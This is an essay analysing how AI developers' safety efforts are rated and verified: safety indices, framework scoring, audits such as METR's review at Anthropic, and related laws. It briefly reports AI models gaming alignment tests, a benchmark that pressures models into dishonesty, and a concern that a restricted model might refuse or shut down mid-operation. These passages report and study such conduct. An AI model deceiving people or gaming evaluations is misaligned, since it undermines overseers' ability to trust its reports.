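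Each of the six domains counts equally toward the total, so a developer gains as much from raising its information sharing grade by one letter as from raising its existential safety grade by one letter. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and publishing more documents is surely easier than improving those plans. Anthropic has a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, and no other developer has a higher grade in either.

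The institute describes only one domain, current harms, as measuring demonstrated outcomes. Of that domain's nine indicators, four are sets of safety benchmarks and one is the company's record of serious incidents, but the other four cover protections or policies, such as watermarks and rules for military use. The 28 indicators in the other domains concern tests, policies, research and disclosures, and most of the evidence for them comes from what companies publish. Five of them record only whether a company signed or submitted something. One of these five covers the institute's own survey, and another covers a statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised.

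No indicator in the index measures how much a developer spends on safety. The closest one covers support for outside researchers, including funding, mentoring and access to models. The institute says it cannot assess spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. A developer that doubled this spending without disclosing it would therefore get no credit.

The index also barely reflected Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, and its overall score fell by only 0.01.

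There are innocent explanations for the grade not falling. The experts graded the whole framework, which they still considered the most detailed, and they praised its provision for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The panel had also gained a member since the previous edition. But if dropping a promise that could have cost billions of dollars to keep does not lower a developer's grade, the index gives developers little reason to make such promises.

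### Scoring the text of a safety framework

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, looks only at safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the people who make the decisions. One criterion asks whether the company defines the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. A company scores zero on a criterion if its framework does not mention the subject, 50 percent for a moderately detailed treatment and 100 percent for an exemplary one. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will".

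Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept. These low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the aviation industry has had decades to develop its practices. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. SaferAI disclosed this, but readers may reasonably trust that result less.

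A company could score 51 percent, nearly triple the median, by adopting the best provision that any of the 12 already has for each criterion. SaferAI scores the text of a framework, which might take policy staff a few months to write, whereas following it could mean delaying a model or hiring a new security team. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may make strong commitments mainly for their reputation, and that conduct can differ from the text. They give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share the results of its safety evaluations, then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them.

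This focus on text explains why SaferAI scores Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the index scores Meta well below. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on some points, while DeepMind's wording more often leaves the company free to decide later. A regulator who wants to hold a company to its commitments should prefer explicit ones, but someone choosing the safer developer should probably give more weight to the research and testing that SaferAI leaves out.

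### What companies did about their White House promises

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more companies joined over the following year. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

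The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80 percent and Apple, which had signed only five months before the deadline, 13 percent. Companies did best on the promise to mark AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them, with an average of 92 percent. Some of these passes were empty, because the companies made no sound or images, but the eight that did still averaged 84 percent. The average was 34 percent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and about 17 percent for protecting model weights. (The results section gives 22.9 percent for weights, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

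Individual indicators show the contrast more clearly.

| What the company had to show | Companies that did, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| It reports uses for which its models are unsuitable | 15 |
| It shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public safety information with government | 2 |
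| Its adversarial testing covers every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team enough resources or authority | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| It supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies scored well where the evidence was also useful advertising or where joining a group was enough, and worse where the work was internal or gave outsiders power over them. But a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. Describing its defences in detail might also help people trying to steal its models. Low security scores are therefore better evidence that companies published little than that they neglected security.

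A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure quantity. OpenAI passed the indicator for advancing safety research in a study that covered evidence up to December 2024, seven months after the company disbanded its Superalignment team. The pass was fair under the rule because OpenAI was still publishing safety research, but the team's shortage of computing power could not affect the result. Meta passed the indicator for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

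These three assessments use 132 criteria between them.

| Assessment | Criteria | Main evidence | Criteria that measure outcomes | Criteria that measure the amount spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 37 | Public information and a company survey | 9, by the institute's own description | 0 |
| SaferAI's framework scores | 65 | The text of safety frameworks | 0 | 0 |
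| White House study | 30 | Companies' own publications | 0 | 0 |

At most 7 percent of the criteria concern outcomes. This is partly unavoidable, because nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen. It also means developers can improve their ratings by writing more, which is cheaper than announcing larger budgets, so the ratings probably encourage excessive documentation more than excessive spending.

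### Benchmarks and safetywashing

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which researchers compare models. Unlike the other criteria, benchmarks seem to measure directly how a model behaves. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on ordinary ability tests into a single capability score. They found that models with higher capability scores also did better on many safety benchmarks. A developer could therefore make its model generally more capable, as it would have done anyway, and present the higher safety score as the result of safety work.

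One remedy is to credit a developer only for the part of its safety score that capability does not explain. Suppose a new model raises its maker's score from 60 to 75, but other models of the same general ability score 74 on average. The developer's safety work then deserves credit for about one of those 15 points. Capability did not raise scores on every safety benchmark. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to look more dangerous.

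In 2025 Ren and many of the same researchers built a benchmark called MASK, which separates honesty from accuracy. It elicits a model's beliefs, then pressures the model to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a developer could not improve a model's honesty score just by making the model bigger.

Rating organisations still use benchmarks, but more cautiously. Three of the index's four benchmark indicators use tests published in 2024. The reviewers called good scores "basic functionality" and noted that high-scoring companies still faced lawsuits over suicides. The Future of Life Institute now treats benchmark results as a minimum standard, not a full picture of a model's safety. One reviewer also used "safety-washing" more broadly, to mean marketing a product as safer than its rivals when they hardly differ on the largest risks. Better benchmarks would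 not stop this, because a company can choose which small difference to advertise.

### How safety limits cost Anthropic government business

In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). After months of negotiation failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain under two different laws, and President Trump banned it from the whole federal government.

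Beyond the lost contract, Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, so a manufacturer that used Claude to answer customers' emails might have had to choose between Claude and its military work. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company put its losses at billions of dollars and said the designation had hurt its reputation before its share offering. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was suing the government, but even $2 billion would be ten times what it promised to its economic research fund.

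Courts have disagreed about what the dispute shows. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking Anthropic's help after calling it a risk.

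On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down in the middle of a military operation. They saw the limits that Anthropic presented as a safeguard as a hazard. This concern is reasonable, because a customer who depends on a system has good reason to want to know when it will refuse to work, but it does not explain why contractors should have had to drop Claude for unrelated work.

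Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling would expose other American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

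Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is better evidence of conviction than most of its gifts. A developer that cared only about a good name could have accepted the terms, kept the business and given a fraction of the proceeds to charity. Anthropic may not have foreseen how much it would lose, since the designation was unprecedented, but it kept its limits after that became clear. The limits could also have earned it some goodwill from employees and from people who fear surveillance, which would have offset part of the loss. Only one of the two limits was about unsafe technology. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but it opposed mass surveillance as a violation of rights.

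The safety researchers who reviewed Anthropic for the index praised its red lines but criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between Claude and a strike on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude. Some politicians attacked Anthropic for restricting the military too much, while some experts thought it had helped the military too much, so no single level of restriction would have satisfied both groups.

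The timing makes the company even harder to judge. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, gives February 24 as the date Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. By February 27, newspapers were reporting that Amodei had rejected the Pentagon's demand. In the same week, the company gave up one potentially expensive commitment and accepted a heavy cost to keep another. An observer who knew only one of these facts would badly misjudge how much Anthropic would sacrifice.

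### Are developers' warnings sincere?

Developers also gain attention by saying their own technology is dangerous. In October 2025, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that a small rival cannot afford to follow. The technology insider who dismissed the warnings about Claude Mythos as hype suspected instead that the frightening claims were meant to help sell a powerful product.

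Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn, answered Sacks's criticism by calling Anthropic "one of the good guys". CSET had earlier taken a favourable view of Anthropic's decision to delay its first chatbot.

The capture theory predicts that large developers will generally welcome safety laws. The index's reviewers credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement but considered OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile, and noted that OpenAI had opposed California's safety law. This counts against capture as a strategy shared by the whole industry. Anthropic could still be pursuing it, since it already publishes more than its rivals and might expect to comply more easily.

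The events of June 2026 count somewhat against the theory that developers exaggerate dangers as marketing. Anthropic had warned that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and it released a related model, Fable 5, with added safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. A developer that exaggerates a danger to attract customers risks a government believing the claim and restricting its product. But we don't know how much Anthropic's warnings influenced the order, and a company might accept that risk if it expected any suspension to be short.

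A warning can also be accurate whatever its motive. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and the maintainers of that software can check the flaws they receive. Nobody can check in the same way whether a developer would stop. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development within days of each other, and the head of Google DeepMind also said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on other leading companies, in several countries, stopping at the same time, so these statements, like Anthropic's revised policy, required little sacrifice.

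## How does verifiable safety spending differ from a display?

Safety spending is verifiable when an independent party can confirm both the amount and the use. Money is easier to check than intentions because it leaves records, but a safety fund's records might show only that the developer made a promise, or only that it paid the bills. Even when both the amount and the use are confirmed, the work may not have made anyone safer.

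### One promise of $1 billion, checked four ways

Suppose a developer announces that it will spend $1 billion on safety over four years. An outsider needs a document with definite terms to confirm the promise itself. A press release may leave the terms open. For example, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power without settling a schedule. A signed contract could specify the total, a yearly minimum, what counts as safety work and a penalty for falling short. The outsider could confirm these terms before the developer spent any money.

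An auditor needs the developer's accounts, and the invoices and payroll records behind them, to confirm the spending. Suppose the developer reports spending $1 billion: $500 million on computing, $250 million on salaries, $50 million on cash grants, and $200 million on free model use for outside researchers. The auditor finds that the developer valued the free use at list price and that providing it cost half as much. The developer therefore spent $900 million.

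Unlike the accounts, computing logs show at least part of what the chips were used for, because they record which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long. Suppose the logs show that $200 million of the computing went into training models for sale, and staff time records show that the safety teams spent a fifth of their hours, worth $50 million, on product features. Outside researchers used half of their free access for work unrelated to safety, and that half cost the developer $50 million. This leaves $600 million of safety work. If the developer's earlier budgets show that it would have spent $350 million of that anyway, the promise added $250 million.

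The auditor needs test results to find out whether the work reduced risk. Testers could try the same 100 attacks on the newest model with and without the safeguards that the money paid for. If 20 attacks succeed without the safeguards and 5 succeed with them, the safeguards work against those attacks. But the danger to the public may not have fallen by three quarters, because attackers could use other methods and a more capable model might do more damage each time an attack succeeds.

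| What the outsider confirms | Main records | Finding in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer made a promise | Signed contract | $1 billion over four years |
| It spent the money | Accounts, invoices, payroll | $900 million |
| The money went to safety work | Computing logs, staff time, earlier budgets | $600 million, of which $250 million was new |
| Risk fell | Tests with and without the safeguards, incident records | 5 successful attacks in 100 instead of 20, with an unknown effect on catastrophes |

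A developer could accurately advertise its programme as a $1 billion promise even though it added only a quarter as much safety work.

### What developers would compete over

When Owaxalagilis bought his copper, three men from outside his tribe used stones to count the blankets. Their tally made the number credible, and therefore easier to compete over. An auditor who confirmed only the size of developers' safety budgets could likewise make it easier for them to compete over spending.

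In the contest for $8 billion of admiration, the four developers together spent $3 billion on visible safety when the audience responded only half as strongly to spending. Suppose the audience responds weakly because it doubts the developers' announcements. If an auditor removed that doubt, spending would double to $6 billion. If society wanted $4 billion of visible safety spending, the audit would turn a $1 billion shortfall into a $2 billion excess.

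Having an auditor confirm how much developers spend on safety would still do some good. Developers could no longer count free model use at list price, and a small developer that kept its promises would stand out from a large one that didn't. But every developer would have a reason to move money into whatever the auditor counted, including money from unseen work that prevents more harm.

Confirming results rather than spending would change what developers compete over. Suppose one developer spends $400 million fixing weaknesses its own testers found, and 3 attacks in 100 still succeed against its model. Another spends $1 billion, mostly on grants and a new institute, and 12 in 100 succeed. If people rank developers by confirmed spending, the second wins, and the first has a reason to spend another $600 million on almost anything. Ranking them by results would instead put the first ahead and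 give the second a reason to fix its model. It would also reward developers for finding cheaper ways to be safe, which a contest over budgets does not. A good test result identifies a careful developer better than a large gift does, because any rich developer can make the gift, but only a careful one can pass the test cheaply.

Competition over results could also go too far. Reducing successful attacks from 3 in 100 to 2 in 100 might cost more than the harm it prevents, and developers might neglect dangers that nobody tests for. The public also might not care about results, since donors in the experiments earned little extra praise for helping more people.

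Recruits may care more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this account, and it does not show whether the rivals adopted the practice. But it suggests that developers compete over whatever recruits can observe. If recruits could see confirmed test results, developers would have more reason to compete over them.

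### When silence counts as bad news

Developers might volunteer for checks that no law requires. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, explained why sellers may disclose even mediocre quality. Buyers will suspect a seller if they know it could prove its quality but doesn't.

Suppose five developers devote 20, 15, 10, 5 and 1 percent of their research spending to safety, and an auditor will confirm any developer's figure for free. If all five stay silent, the public assumes each spends the average, about 10 percent. The developers at 20 and 15 percent therefore gain by publishing. The public then knows that the silent ones average just over 5 percent, so the developer at 10 percent publishes too. The last two average 3 percent, so the one at 5 percent also publishes. Only the developer at 1 percent has nothing to gain by publishing, but the public can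 now infer its figure from its silence.

Neither Anthropic's filings nor the reports on OpenAI's finances contain such a figure. The argument depends on several conditions, most of which are doubtful here.

For disclosure to work, publishing must do developers little harm. Suppose publishing hurts a developer as much as having the public assume its safety spending is 6 percentage points lower, perhaps because rivals learn something about its research. The developers at 20 and 15 percent would still publish, but the one at 10 percent would gain less than 5 points by publishing, so it would stay silent. The public then could not tell it apart from the developer at 1 percent.

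The audience must also know that the developer has the information. A company that has never separated safety research from other research may honestly have no figure to publish, and a careless company can offer the same excuse. A regulator could remove this excuse by requiring every developer to calculate its safety spending the same way, even if publication remained voluntary.

People must also agree on what counts as good news. Safety researchers might admire a developer that spends 20 percent on safety, while investors might wonder why it spends so much. The developer could then stay silent because its figure is high. Finally, people must be suspicious enough of silence. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people who received no information assumed the worst much less readily than the theory predicts, and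 senders with bad news exploited this by staying silent.

Competition over safety spending can put pressure on developers only if auditors can check what they spend. Otherwise, a developer could claim to spend 20 percent on safety without doing so.

### From verifiable claims to audits

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and many co-authors argued that developers earn trust by supporting their claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy with evidence that other people can assess. Among other things, they recommended that a laboratory measure in great detail the computing power that a single project uses. Checking safety spending would require such measurements for every large project.

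Six years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a profession of auditors who would verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The auditors would have secure access to information that the public cannot see, which could include the insides of models, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The proposal is mainly about risk rather than budgets, but its definition of verification covers any specific claim or commitment, so the same auditors could check a promise of $1 billion.

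They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor has to take on trust. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor uses more private information and examines the company as a whole. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

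How thoroughly an auditor checks is separate from what the auditor checks. An auditor might confirm that risk fell by reading only the developer's own test results, or confirm a payment by tracing it through the bank. People could easily give the first finding too much weight because whether risk fell is the more important question.

Findings about safety results also go out of date. The $900 million the developer spent is a fixed figure, but the number of successful attacks may change with the next model update. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Confirming results is a recurring cost, whereas an auditor can confirm a year's spending once.

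Ajeya Cotra argues that verification should not come first, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra worked on the investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) proposes that outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. This vagueness in companies' claims is a serious problem for confirming that risk fell. It matters much less for confirming that a developer spent money on a particular team, because accountants and engineers already know how to record that.

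### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest thing to such an audit so far took place at Anthropic, which announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details about computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information instead and publish their conclusions.

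METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The study took roughly half a year of one person's work, a tiny cost beside a $200 million fund.

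METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The assessment did not measure safety spending, but data on computing and staff are much of what an auditor would need to do so. Anthropic has shown that a developer can open such records to outsiders.

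The public saw much less than METR did. Anthropic could redact any private information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions protected "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

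Because METR disclosed the redactions, readers knew that evidence was missing. They could not conclude that the missing evidence was bad for Anthropic, since a company might hide a research method because it works well. But an independent reviewer had seen the evidence and still reached the published conclusions, which limits what Anthropic could have been hiding.

The access also revealed information that the public could not have found. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report stated this less confidently, with a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low,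 but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement may have been literally correct, but it gave readers little idea how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

The terms of such reviews vary widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Even an unused veto matters, because if a developer can block reviews that nobody knows about, outsiders will see only the favourable ones and won't notice that any are missing.

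### The dismissals at OpenAI

METR would have needed more than records. An auditor might see from a computing log that a job used 10,000 chips for a week, but still need the engineer who ran it to explain what it was for. Verification therefore depends on what employees feel free to tell outsiders.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the researchers had done.

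The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

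The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. A developer needs to control secrets that could help criminals or competitors, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful work. But OpenAI has published no details that would let anyone judge whether the rule was reasonable or whether the researchers broke it. The researchers cannot show what OpenAI's investigators were thinking.

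The dismissals could make verification harder even if they were justified. The three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. An employee who doesn't know what they are allowed to say may answer an evaluator's questions as briefly as possible. A developer could reduce this problem by agreeing with the evaluator in advance on which subjects staff may discuss, and promising not to punish staff for discussing them.

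California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers either to public authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. That protection does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

### What the laws and proposals cover

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the model for several other laws. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies power to verify their claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models, including the role of outside evaluators, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York and Illinois have followed with similar measures. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

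None of this requires a developer to publish what it spends on safety. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about whether a developer is following its own framework, so if a developer wrote a $1 billion commitment into its framework and then lied about keeping it, California could fine it. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the commitment, and the developer can avoid that risk by leaving budgets out of its framework.

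The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closer to making safety spending verifiable. Besides writing a safety framework, signatories whose models pose the largest risks agree to report on those models to the EU's AI Office and, in many cases, obtain outside evaluations. They also agree that management will oversee the allocation of enough staff, money and computing power to the people responsible for those risks. The code sets no minimum for these resources and does not require signatories to publish the amounts, so the AI Office might learn that a safety team is short of computing power without the public finding out.

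The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a weaker commitment. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call commits them to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

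Amodei's proposals from the same month would go much further. He wants legislation to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside developers, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and the overall pace of development. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training.

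| Measure | Status | Does it cover safety spending? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Law in California | No, unless a developer puts a budget in its own framework |
| RAISE Act | Law in New York | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code linked to a binding law | Yes, but only by requiring adequate resources, with no set amount |
| Paris Call | Voluntary declaration | No |
| Amodei's proposals | Proposed legislation | No budget, but a compulsory delay |

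The compulsory delay may be the most useful of these for spending. If waiting costs a developer $20 million a day in lost progress, a 60-day wait costs $1.2 billion. An evaluator inside the company could confirm the dates from its computing logs without deciding which research counts as safety. Because every developer would have to wait, a developer could gain status from waiting only by choosing to wait longer than the law requires.

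### Objections to checking

Developers object that audits expose secrets. This objection is more convincing for audits of research results than for audits of how much a developer devotes to safety. A detailed account of successful attacks could help criminals, and a description of training methods could help competitors. But if an auditor confirmed only that at least 10 percent of a developer's computing power went to safety research, a rival could not use this to build a better model. For more sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of the audit team read it on the company's premises. The board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report, while the public would get a summary. Cotra worries that under such arrangements, outsiders who never see the evidence cannot tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one. Publishing the method and a list of what is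 missing, as METR did, partly addresses this concern.

Another objection is that the auditors are not really independent. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it did receive free use of Anthropic's models, and it acknowledges similar help from other companies. It also needs the companies' permission for access. People also move between auditors and developers. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI. None of this proves bias, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. In May, METR (2026) judged that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

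The greater danger is that developers will choose evaluators who never write such reviews. Anthropic itself proposed a remedy in its June 2026 policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Decoder reports that evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and that a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from shopping for the most lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body to audit the auditors. If every developer paid into a fund that someone else distributed, evaluators would have one less reason to please the developers they evaluate.

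Developers could also game whatever an auditor measures. If the auditor counts computing labelled as safety research, managers may label more of it that way. If the auditor counts successful attacks, they may train the model to resist the attacks on the list. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. An auditor can make gaming harder by choosing computing jobs at random and interviewing the people who ran them, or by changing the attacks without notice. These precautions need good methods and skilled people, and both are still in short supply. In a critique of OpenAI's proposals for regulating AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI had worked out in much more detail how federal law should override state law than how safety would be measured or who would assess it.

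The hardest objection for an accountant is that much safety work is also product work, and no log can show which purpose the engineers were serving. An auditor could report work that serves only safety separately from work that serves both purposes. In the example, the $600 million might consist of $150 million for safety alone and $450 million for both. Readers could look mainly at the $150 million to judge how much the developer sacrificed. If they want to know whether the model is safe, they could ignore both figures and look at the tests, because a safeguard protects people just as well if it also helps to sell the model.
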